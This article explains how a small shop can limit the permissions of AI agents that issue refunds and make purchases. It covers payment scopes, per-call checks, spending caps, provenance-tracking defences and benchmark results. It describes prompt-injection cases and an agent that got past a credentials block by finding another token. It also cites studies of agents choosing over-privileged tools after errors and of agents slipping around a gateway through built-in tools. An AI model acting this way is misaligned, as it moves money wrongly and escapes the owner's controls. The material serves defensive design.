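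Suppose a café connects an agent that takes lunch orders by message and charges customers' cards. The owner never meant it to give refunds, but the token that lets it charge $12 for a lunch also lets it refund that lunch and yesterday's. Likewise, a refund agent can take payments. If it also has `PAYMENTS_READ`, it can list customers' stored cards and might charge one by mistake. A wrong refund costs the business money, but a wrong charge takes money from a customer, who may then dispute it.

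Sending the customer a payment link doesn't solve the problem, because creating the link also requires `PAYMENTS_WRITE`. The café could instead let the agent create the order with `ORDERS_WRITE` and have the customer pay at the counter. Or the agent could send an invoice, for which Square requires `ORDERS_WRITE` and `INVOICES_WRITE`, plus `PAYMENTS_WRITE` only if the invoice will charge a stored card. Either way, the agent can't issue refunds, but the café doesn't get paid immediately.

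Choosing a different request can also narrow an agent's access. Square lists both the `ORDERS_READ` and `ORDERS_WRITE` permissions for retrieving a single order, but only `ORDERS_READ` for retrieving a batch of orders. A lookup agent can therefore request a batch of one and get the order without gaining permission to change it.

Square's MCP server connects an AI application to the full API. If a general request tool passes along any call the model requests, individual operations can no longer be hidden, and the token's permissions become the main limit. Square recommends its hosted version, where the owner signs in through OAuth and authorises only the permissions the application needs.

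A merchant can also run the server on their own computer, using an access token and an optional setting, `DISALLOW_WRITES`, that restricts the server to reading data. This setting is outside the model, so a persuasive e-mail can't turn it off. However, it restricts only the server program and leaves the token's permissions unchanged. An agent that can also run commands on that computer might find the token, as the PocketOS agent did, and send a refund request straight to Square. Because the setting blocks all writes, it suits an agent that only looks things up, but it can't allow refunds while blocking price edits.

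A Square merchant who needs a permission narrower than `PAYMENTS_WRITE` has to build it. The shop's own software could hold the token and give the model a single tool that charges an open order. The model would never receive the token, and the software would contain no code for issuing refunds. The protection would depend on that software having no bugs and on the agent having no other way to reach the token.

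### Three agents for one shop

To follow the principle of least privilege, the hypothetical shop could divide its agent's work among three agents, each with its own key. The table assumes that the shop keeps its orders and prices with its payment processor.

| Agent | Reads customer e-mail | Stripe permissions | Square permissions | What else they allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Yes | `charge_read` | `ORDERS_READ`, `PAYMENTS_READ` | Reading other customers' purchases |
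| Refund | No | `charge_write` (to confirm in a sandbox) | `PAYMENTS_READ`, `PAYMENTS_WRITE` | Refunding any eligible sale; on Square, also taking payments |
| Price | No | `product_read`, `plan_write` | `ITEMS_READ`, `ITEMS_WRITE` | Changing any price; on Square, also deleting products |

If each agent has its own key, limited to its task, the agent that reads e-mail can't change prices. A thief who steals the price key can't use it to issue refunds. A stolen lookup key could expose customers' purchases but can't move money. If refunds go wrong, the owner can revoke the refund key while the lookup agent continues to answer questions about deliveries.

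But the refund agent can still refund all $1.08 million of recent sales. A stranger's text may also reach it, as in the earlier order notes example, if the lookup agent copies that text into its request. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as one party delegates work to another. Here it grows, because a read-only agent is asking an agent that can refund for help, and the refund agent could become a confused deputy.

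The shop can reduce this risk by having the lookup agent send the refund agent only an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Planted text could still cause the lookup agent to send a false request, but the text would never reach the refund agent, so it couldn't give that agent a new task.

The drawback is that the refund agent no longer sees the customer's e-mail, so it has to accept "arrived broken" without the photo or wording that might have raised doubts. Each hand-off also adds a chance of error. The shop issues 4,380 refunds a year, so if the lookup agent passed on the wrong order number once in every hundred, about 44 a year would go wrong. That error rate is invented, but a shop could measure its own before dividing the work.

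The owner also has three keys to test and replace, and some requests need more than one of them. If a customer asks for the difference after a price cut, somebody has to check the old payment, look up the new price and issue a refund. The owner could give the refund agent read access to prices, which is fairly harmless. But if the owner adds a permission for every such request, the three keys may eventually allow much the same things.

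Noyan proposes adjusting an agent's permissions to its task. Each role has a maximum set of permissions, a classifier estimates what the current task requires, and rules forbid dangerous combinations. In the shop, a question about delivery would give the agent access only to order lookup, and the rules would prevent any task from combining access to customer e-mail with permission to edit prices. Text planted in an e-mail might cause a classifier that reads it to misjudge the task, so the role's maximum and the rules would have to apply regardless of the classifier's output.

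### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

The owner of a small shop can write a permission table by hand. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) point out that this becomes harder when agents use dozens of services, and that hand-written policies require security expertise. They also object to having a language model enforce the limits, because that gives no rigorous guarantee.

The MiniScope framework starts from the fact that some permissions contain others. On Stripe, `charge_write` includes everything in `charge_read`, so `charge_read` is the smaller permission. Containment can't rank `charge_write` against `plan_write`, because neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope assigns weights to settle the choices that containment leaves open. It then solves an integer program to find the set of yes-or-no choices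 that meets certain conditions with the lowest total weight.

A simplified version for the shop would work as follows. Let x_s be 1 if the key receives permission s and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_s be the cost assigned to that permission. The program minimises

Σ c_s x_s

on the condition that at least one of the chosen permissions covers each operation the task requires. Suppose `charge_read` costs 1, `charge_write` costs 5 and `plan_write` costs 6. For a task that only looks up a payment, the program chooses `charge_read`. For one that looks up a payment and refunds it, the program chooses `charge_write` alone, because that already includes reading. Once somebody has listed the required operations, no language model takes part in the calculation. If a model draws up that list, however, planted text may still influence the result.

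The costs assigned to permissions matter because a task can have more than one minimal answer. Suppose the shop will give Anna either a refund or a credit on her balance for her broken lamp. The refund requires `charge_write` and the credit requires `customer_write`. Either permission is enough, and neither contains the other. The program chooses the credit if `customer_write` costs 4 and the refund if it costs 6. This choice also determines what else the agent could do, since a key with `charge_write` could refund any sale and a key with `customer_write` could alter any customer's record. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best answer is the only one. An owner should therefore treat the costs as a policy decision and review them before trusting the result.

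Calculating which permissions an agent needs cannot make them narrower than the ones the payment company offers. On Square, for example, a refund agent still needs `PAYMENTS_WRITE`, which also lets it take payments.

The Model Context Protocol recommends a more gradual approach, in which an agent starts with minimal access and requests more as needed. The agent's choices then affect how much access it receives, so it matters whether agents tend to request more than a job requires.

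### Do agents choose more powerful tools than they need?

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated tasks in eight areas, including business, healthcare and databases. Each task offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the job. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools used the normal personnel process, with its checks and log, while one of the powerful tools wrote directly to the database.

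The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent had up to five turns. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In the business tasks, which include finance and e-commerce, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8 percent for Qwen3-8B. Agents were much more likely to escalate after errors. GPT-5.2, for example, chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

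These rates would overstate the problem in a shop whose tools usually work. When Parkinson and colleagues repeated the tasks without tool errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1 percent of them. The results also vary between studies. In tasks with tool errors, Llama-3.1-8B made an over-privileged choice 55.9 percent of the time in the original study but only 12.9 percent in the repeat. However, the five larger models in both studies ranked in nearly the same order.

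The effect of errors still matters to a shop, because a narrow key produces an error whenever the agent tries something the key doesn't allow. The experiments used temporary faults, so they don't show how agents respond to a permanent refusal. In the PocketOS case, though, the agent hit a credentials problem before it looked for another token. A shop's agent that couldn't issue a refund might create a coupon instead, if its key allowed that.

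Parkinson and colleagues tested two simple remedies on eight models. The first was an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error before moving to a stronger one. The second was a label on each tool showing whether it could read, write or administer, with a power score from 1 to 10. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. The last column shows the percentage of tasks it completed without using a powerful tool.

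| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no help → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

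The middle columns overstate how much the labels help. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool, which no longer counted as premature. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. On four of the models, labels alone mostly delayed escalation in this way.

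Adding labels to the instruction didn't always help either. GPT-5.2 completed 68.9 percent of tasks safely with the instruction alone, slightly more than with both. Claude completed 30.0 percent safely with the instruction alone and 20.0 percent with both. Claude scored low mostly because it was cautious. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A shop would often prefer this from a refund agent, since a person can still issue a late refund but may struggle to recover a wrong one.

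The content of the labels mattered. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant response times, premature escalation didn't fall significantly on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 18.6 to 30.7 percent. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, labels still helped when 30 percent of the scores were random. But labels are text in the model's input, so the shop has to take them from a source outsiders can't edit.

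Yang and colleagues also trained small Qwen models on examples of agents retrying ordinary tools after errors, then used reinforcement learning to reward that behaviour. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell to 27.0 percent, with little change in its scores on general tests. Ordinary safety training taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse far more harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

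Most shops use a model someone else trained, so in practice they can change only the instructions, the labels and the key. With both the instruction and the labels, GPT-5.2 had the best result in the table. It never escalated prematurely, but it still used a powerful tool in 2.4 percent of tasks, or about 13 of the 544. A key without permission for those tools would have blocked all 13.

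## What should check each transaction the agent proposes?

A key that lets the agent refund Anna for a broken lamp also lets it refund Beth for an intact one. Whether a particular refund should go through depends on the order and the amount, which the model fills in each time, often just after reading a stranger's e-mail.

Most agent software checks only that those values are of the type given in the tool's definition. A refund with the word "lamp" in place of an amount fails, but a refund of $400 passes just as one of $40 does, and Beth's order number passes just as Anna's does. To tell them apart, a shop needs a per-call check, which is an automatic decision, made outside the model, about whether a specific tool call may run with its actual values.

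### What three toolkits check by default

Developers often build agents on a framework, a package of ready-made code that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited two common frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's API. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use, but none included a default check on each call's values that gives the same result for the same call and blocks the call if anything goes wrong.

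LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input, and runs it. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but the value that code returns doesn't stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the requested tool exists, then runs it with whatever values the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't raise a security alert. The Stripe toolkit allows only actions that are on the merchant's list and permitted by the API key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment the model supplied.

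To show that the gap matters, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system and the account changed, which would cause a real shop to lose its next payout.

The audit covered specific versions of public client code as of June 2026. It did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which might apply further checks. It also did not report a vulnerability in the usual sense, since developers can add a check to any of the three. A shop owner who hires someone to build an agent should ask whether that person added one.

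### Five calls at the lamp shop

Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, is a small program that sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model. It puts each proposed call through these stages and refuses at the first failure:

1. The tool must be on the owner's list. A tool that the owner never listed fails, and so does a misspelled version of a listed one.
2. Any value that the policy restricts, such as a payout account, must be among the permitted values.
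3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key, trusted software must have supplied one.
5. ScopeGate refuses by default. The call runs only if it has passed every other stage, and an error in the check itself counts as a refusal.

Suppose Anna's order 1128 came to $120, including $40 for the lamp. The shop's policy lists two tools, order lookup and refunds. It caps each refund at $50 and requires an idempotency key. When Anna writes in, ordinary software finds the orders on her account and lets the agent refund only 1128 while it handles her complaint. The check would treat five proposed calls as follows.

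| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 1128, with a key | Runs | Passes every stage |
| Set the price of the lamp to $4 | Refused | The price tool is not on the list |
| Refund $40 on order 1182, with a key | Refused | The order belongs to Beth |
| Refund order 1128, with a key but no amount | Refused | A missing amount is not a number |
| Refund $40 on order 1128, without a key | Refused | A retry could pay twice |

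The third call contains the swapped-digit mistake that earlier led to five wrong records, but here it does no damage. The fourth would have refunded the whole $120.

Limiting the agent to order 1128 gives it much the same narrow authority as Hardy's capability. But the limit depends on knowing who wrote the e-mail, and sender addresses are easy to forge. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a gateway that requires a cryptographic signature on every user's message. Customers won't sign their e-mails, but a shop could have them log in to start a claim. A forger would gain little from refunds anyway, since Stripe returns the money to the card that paid.

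The agent must also have no way around the check. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools for running commands and reaching the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. A shop is safest keeping the refund key inside the checking program, so the agent has no key to use elsewhere.

This also affects where to put the check. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the payment company is hard to bypass but can often identify only who holds the key. A checking program that holds the key and can also read the shop's order records has some of both advantages.

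### Why the model can't write its own limits

It would be simpler to let the agent read Anna's e-mail, find the order number and add it to the permitted list, but the check would then compare the model's output with itself and always pass. If planted text made the model choose order 1182, that number would appear in both the call and the list.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires every part of the policy to come from data that the operator controls and no model has produced, even indirectly. That rules out having a model draft the rules in advance or update them during a conversation. The policy also has to stay fixed until the conversation ends.

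The ban on letting a model draft rules seems too strict for a small shop. If the model suggests a $50 ceiling before it has read any customer's e-mail, and the owner reviews the rule and types it in, an attacker has had no chance to influence the rule. The owner might still miss a badly drafted rule, but people write bad rules too. The ban on letting the model update rules is much easier to defend, because by then it may have read an attacker's text.

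The model's output can also reach the check through the shop's own records. If the e-mail agent can edit the customer's address on an order, and the checking program uses that address to decide who owns the order, the agent can indirectly change the permitted list. The shop owner has to make sure the agent can't write to any field the check relies on.

### Forty refunds of $49

Suppose the checking program has a $50 ceiling on each refund but doesn't check that the refund is for the customer who wrote in. If a planted instruction or a fault makes the agent issue 40 refunds of $49 on 40 different orders, every refund passes and the shop loses $1,960. A lower ceiling would mainly make the agent less useful, because the average legitimate refund is $40.

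A cumulative cap limits the total over a period. With a cap of $600 a day, the first 12 refunds come to $588 and go through. The thirteenth would bring the total to $637, so the program refuses it and the 27 after it. The same cap would stop the fastest fault considered earlier, a wrong $30 refund every second, after 20 seconds. If nobody noticed the fault for 90 days, the cap would let through at most $54,000, or 5 percent of the $1.08 million the shop could otherwise lose.

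ScopeGate's published procedure caps each call but keeps no running total, so a shop would have to add one. aiAuthZ limits how often an agent can use each tool, but Kodathala accepts that a series of permitted calls can still add up to an unwanted result. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

The arithmetic is easy for a single shop, but the details can go wrong. If the total stands at $560 and two $40 refunds arrive together, the program may check both against $560 and approve them, bringing the total to $640. It has to reserve the money for one refund before it considers the next. A cap that resets at midnight also allows $588 in refunds just before midnight and another $588 just after, or $1,176 within minutes. Applying the cap to the total over the previous 24 hours avoids this.

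Choosing the size of the cap is harder. The shop normally refunds $480 a day, so a $600 cap leaves room for only three more refunds of $40. If a supplier sends a faulty batch of lamps, honest customers' refunds will reach the cap by lunchtime. An attacker could also use up the allowance early in the day and leave other customers waiting for refunds. A higher cap reduces both problems but increases the possible loss. The shop could add a smaller cap for each customer, so that no one person can use up the day's allowance.

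The cap should also cover store credits, gift card value and other ways of giving money back. Otherwise the losses may move to those, as they moved from discounts to refunds in Project Vend.

Price edits need a different rule, because nobody knows in advance how many customers will buy at the new price. Even with a limit of 10 percent per change, five cuts could take the $40 lamp to $23.62, below the $25 the shop pays for it. The program should compare each new price with a fixed reference, such as the supplier's price, instead of the last price the agent set.

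A shop can also hold refunds before sending them. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, built a monitor for coding agents that can postpone a doubtful action and let the agent carry on with a stand-in result. This lets the monitor take later events into account before the action becomes irreversible. If the shop held each refund for an hour, the checking program could check all 40 together. Customers would hardly notice, since card refunds take days to arrive. But the shop would also have to hold the agent's message to the customer. Otherwise, Anna might read that her money was on its way, only for the shop to refuse the refund an hour later.

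### When a retry becomes a second refund

Caps don't prevent duplicates, because two $40 refunds for Anna's lamp fit within both the daily cap and Stripe's own limit.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate refunds. It is a label, such as "claim-507-lamp", that the processor stores with the refund's result. If the software sends the request again with the same label, the processor returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

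A key doesn't prevent duplicate refunds if the software creates a new one for each attempt. Suppose the refund tool generates a random key every time it runs. A retry inside the tool can reuse that key. But if the tool stops retrying and reports an error, the model may call it again, which generates a new key. The processor then receives two requests with different keys and pays both. Both requests would also pass ScopeGate, because its procedure checks only that a key is present.

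The key therefore has to identify the claim, and it should come from the shop's records. A key based only on the order number and amount could block a legitimate refund. If Anna had bought two $40 lamps and both arrived broken, the second refund would look like a repeat of the first. Combining the claim number with the item avoids this, provided the shop doesn't open two claims for one complaint. Anna might write again if she gets no reply, so the software should look for an existing claim on the same item before it opens another. Processors may eventually delete old keys, so the shop should also keep its own record of refunds paid.

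### What the tests of ScopeGate found

In a companion benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action after reading planted instructions that fitted their task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a business might use for large volumes of messages, did so at an average rate of 60.3%. The 15 flagship models averaged 18.9%. The test environment blocked these attempts, and no money moved.

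The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini made the attempt every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, while some flagship models had high rates. Price may also be a poor guide. Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 models, and the most expensive model refused only half of the scenarios. *Bounded Agents* (2026) is more encouraging about leading models, citing a public contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models complied at least occasionally, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

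Mellafe Zuvic then tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared calls that it should refuse, including calls with altered account names, misspelled tools, strange amounts and missing keys. The final version refused them all. An earlier version had allowed one whose amount was "not a number", a special value in computing. That version refused any amount above the $50 ceiling, but a test of whether "not a number" is greater than 50 is always false. ScopeGate now allows a call only if it can confirm that the amount is within range.

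In another test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and learned from ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.

It would be surprising if many calls had got through, because a program that compares an account with a short list should give the right answer every time. The tests are useful mainly for finding programming mistakes like the one above. They are less useful for judging whether an owner can write a good list, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that they rule out every bypass.

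There is much less evidence on wrongful refusals. In the main control test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but a check that wrongly refused 26 percent of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about one time in 20. With that refusal rate, the shop would turn away about three of its 12 refunds a day. On a set of banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient because the recipient was not yet on the list.

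### Rules about values, or a record of where they came from

A shop that doesn't want to write its own checking program can use a policy language. Cedar is a general language for authorisation rules, which Amazon uses in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language designed for agents. Its rules name a tool and the conditions the tool's inputs must meet, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In either language, an owner could write a rule that permits refunds of up to $50. The shop's own software would have to supply the running total of refunds, because a rule of this kind checks one call at a time.

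Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages don't suit agents, whose needs change during a task. In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether each change would allow any call that the old policy did not. Changes that allow no new calls take effect automatically. Somebody has to approve any expansion, unless the owner has set Progent to accept or reject them all. Only 6 percent of the changes in their tests were expansions.

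This doesn't meet Mellafe Zuvic's requirement, but it prevents a manipulated model from widening its own authority without anyone noticing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hand-written policies can contain errors and that updates may loosen the rules after the agent reads hostile text. The solver addresses the risk from updates only if the approver is careful.

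Progent also assumes that a trusted user sets the task, but at the lamp shop, refund requests come from customers. If Progent treated Anna's e-mail as the task, a stranger would be shaping the policy. If it treated the e-mail as data, refunding her order would require expanding the policy's permissions, and somebody would have to approve nearly every refund. The owner would probably write fixed rules for refunds instead, much as they would with ScopeGate.

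CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where each value came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). One model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program that fixes the possible steps in advance. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but has no access to tools. As the program runs, CaMeL records each value's origin, and its policies can refuse a tool call on that basis.

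The shop's owner might ask CaMeL to process complaints about broken goods. The program would extract an order number from each e-mail, look up the order and, if the customer reports damage, refund the item. Text in the e-mail couldn't add a step that changes prices, but it could still supply Beth's order number. The owner would therefore also need a policy that accepts an order only if it comes from the sender's own account record. ScopeGate could enforce that rule with a list, but provenance tracking is more useful when no list exists, such as when an agent pays invoices from new suppliers.

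*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a middle course, a system called SEAgent that labels each agent, tool and database and applies rules to how information moves between them. A rule could block any refund by an agent that has read outside e-mail. In the lamp shop, that would also block every legitimate refund, because customers ask for refunds by e-mail. SEAgent can refer a call to a person instead of blocking it, but that person would then have to review every refund requested by e-mail.

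CaMeL doesn't automatically protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and an attacker still obtained private data. One agent had included text from a database in its instructions to another, which then treated that text as trusted. Their remedy is to send database values separately from the instructions, much as the lamp shop's lookup agent could send the refund agent only a few fixed fields.

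### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these defences on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents do everyday jobs while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. Its 97 ordinary tasks cover office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. The 16 banking tasks include paying bills and sending money, so they come closest to a shop's refunds.

Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. They used GPT-4o and automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

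Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran Progent and CaMeL on the full benchmark. *Bounded Agents* tested Progent with hand-written rules, and *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a simpler defence, a tool filter, in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest before work begins. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed during the attacks.

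| Defence | Tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | All four areas | 3.8% | 53.6% | *SecureClaw* |
| CaMeL | All four areas | 0% | 31.0% | *SecureClaw* |
| Progent, hand-written rules | Banking | 0% | 59.7% | *Bounded Agents* |
| Tool filter | Banking | 0% | 25.0% | *The Same Zero* |
| No defence | Banking | 4.3% | 86.6% | *The Same Zero* |

The studies used different models and settings, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. *SecureClaw* and *Bounded Agents* also present competing systems, whose developers had less reason to optimize Progent and CaMeL. In *SecureClaw*'s test without attacks, Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks and CaMeL completed 29. *SecureClaw*'s own system also completed 59, so some of the failures may be due to the underlying model.

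CaMeL's policies can sharply reduce the number of tasks it completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5 percent) with policies switched on. Without them, it completed roughly twice as many, about the same as the rival system presented in that paper. But planted text could then still supply a false order number for a refund that was already part of the plan.

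Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, with policies off, most of the failures they examined occurred because CaMeL had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. If a lookup showed that the job needed another step, the agent couldn't add one. That may matter less to a shop whose refunds follow the same few steps every time. Completion rates also fell less for stronger models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered them by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the best two.

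Hempel and colleagues' Kairos struck a better balance between blocking attacks and completing ordinary tasks. Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7 percent when it had no defence. Completion fell to 42.7 percent when the monitor had to refuse every action that its written policy didn't clearly allow, instead of letting a language model decide the doubtful cases. That model can be fooled, but it can approve only actions that the policy leaves open. A shop could check refunds in the same way, using fixed rules for the account and the cap and a model for the rest.

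An attack success rate of zero can also have several causes. The tool filter reached zero partly by leaving agents unable to do their jobs. In *The Same Zero*, a defence that relied on stronger instructions to the model let no attacks through in one test environment but 1.9 percent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and warned that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for that model.

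AgentDojo is outdated in other ways. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) placed different texts in ten of its tasks and found that the benchmark's standard attack had no effect on any of the models. The models were more likely to follow an instruction from another person whose records they were reading, such as a friend who had sent a payment. A shop's agent regularly reads that sort of text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's planted text overwrites information the agent needs, including a bill it is supposed to pay. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the attack, so completion rates during attacks can look worse than they should.

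Fixed rules on refunds seem the better starting point for the lamp shop. The shop knows its orders, prices and customers, so it can list most permitted values without tracking where each one came from. Given the benchmark results, the shop has little reason to accept CaMeL's extra failures for such a routine job.

### A refund that passes every check

The main objection to these checks is that a refund can pass all of them even when the customer is lying. Suppose Anna's lamp arrived intact, but she says it broke. She writes from her own account about her own order. The amount is $40, the shop is under its daily cap, and the idempotency key is new. ScopeGate allows the refund. CaMeL does too, because her claim only selects a step that was already in the plan. Surapani and colleagues make the related point that a call can have valid values and still violate the purpose of the task.

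The shop can check some of what the claim implies against its own records, though no rule about the tool call can establish whether the lamp was broken. The shop can confirm that the courier delivered the parcel, that the claim came within the return period and that it hasn't already refunded the item. It can also count the customer's earlier claims, but a customer who lies once would still pass these checks.

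The shop could require the customer to return the lamp, and refund only when the warehouse scans the parcel. The refund would then depend on something that somebody at the shop has seen rather than on the customer's word, although the parcel might contain the wrong item, as Pandora has found. If the shop pays $8 for return postage and everyone who is lying gives up, the rule saves $40 on each false claim and costs $8 on each honest one. With 12 claims a day, it breaks even when two are false. If fewer are false, the shop would lose less money by refunding lamps without requiring a return.

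The checks are still useful, although the objection is right about fraud. People lied to cashiers to get refunds long before there were AI agents. An agent adds losses mostly through speed, repetition and claims from strangers who have bought nothing, and the checks limit these. If the agent can refund only the order of the customer who contacted it, each false claim requires a real purchase and can't return more than that customer paid. A thousand false claims would require a thousand orders, and the cap would stop payments after the first $600 each day.

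False claims could still spread if customers told each other that the agent accepts every claim. The number of claims would rise while each one looked normal, so the first sign might be the shop reaching its cap several days in a row. Raising the cap would then be a mistake. The owner could instead require returns from customers with an earlier claim and send other customers to staff.

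## Can the payment credential itself carry the spending limit?

The checks described so far work because the shop's own program can hold the refund key. An agent that buys things has to pay through someone else's checkout, and the simplest way to allow that is to give it a card number.

Suppose the hypothetical shop adds a buying agent, which orders ten lamp boxes at $16 each and two rolls of tape at $10 each, for $180 in total. If the owner gives the agent a business card with a $10,000 credit limit, only the agent's instructions limit the purchase to $180. The card number also works at other sellers, for larger amounts and next month, and anyone who finds it in the agent's logs can use it.

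A payment company can instead issue a credential for this order alone. A merchant limit stops the agent from spending the money elsewhere, and an amount limit stops it from buying a hundred boxes. The amount needs a currency, since 180 pounds is worth more than 180 dollars. An expiry time stops a forgotten credential from being used later, and a single-use limit prevents a second charge. If all five limits hold, a mistake or theft can cost the owner at most $180. The credential then works much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

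### A $180 order through Link

Link is Stripe's consumer wallet, which stores a person's cards and bank accounts. According to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, an agent accesses the wallet with a token that represents one Link customer, and Stripe's ordinary API keys don't work there. An agent therefore can't use the shop's refund key to spend from the owner's Link account.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* sets out the process, which for the supply order would go as follows:

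1. The agent fills the supplier's cart and finds that the supplier uses an ordinary card form.
2. It creates a spend request for $180, with the supplier's name and web address and at least 100 characters on what it is buying and why. It adds an idempotency key in case it has to retry.
3. Link shows the request to the owner on its website or in its app. The owner has 30 minutes to respond before the request expires.
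4. The agent keeps checking the status. Once the owner approves, it can retrieve a card number that works for one purchase.
5. The agent enters that number in the supplier's form. It never receives the owner's real card number.

Some checkouts reveal the shipping cost only after the buyer enters a card. If this supplier adds $12, the agent has to raise the request to $192 and the owner has to approve it again. If the increase fails, the request stays valid for $180, and the agent may have to cancel it and start over. This is a nuisance, but it lets the owner refuse the extra charge.

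The wait for approval can also lead to a duplicate order. Stripe's command-line tool stops waiting after ten minutes by default, but the owner still has another 20 minutes to approve the request. If the agent treats the timeout as a failure and creates a new request with a new idempotency key, the owner might approve both and receive 20 boxes. The agent's software should look up the first request before it creates a second.

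A Link account can also have cumulative caps for one day and for thirty days, though either may be set to unlimited.

Stripe already offers agent payments to Link customers in the United States and Canada, who can also buy from sellers in other countries. Stripe has also announced that US consumers can have Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, shop for them by connecting it to Link.

### Virtual cards and shared payment tokens

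The one-time number in the supply order is a virtual card, which Link issues by default because it works in a regular card form. A shared payment token has no card number to type in, so the agent passes the token to the seller's software. That software has to support such tokens, either directly or through the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard for payments between programs. Link also issues a third credential, the Link pay token, for supported Stripe checkout pages.

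| Credential | Where it works | Who identifies the seller | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable card number | Any seller that takes the card | Nobody in advance | Until it expires or the owner cancels it |
| Virtual card | Ordinary card forms | The agent | One purchase; 12 hours in Stripe's example |
| Shared payment token | Sellers whose software accepts it | Link | One purchase |
| Link pay token | Supported Stripe checkouts | Link | One purchase, within 30 minutes |

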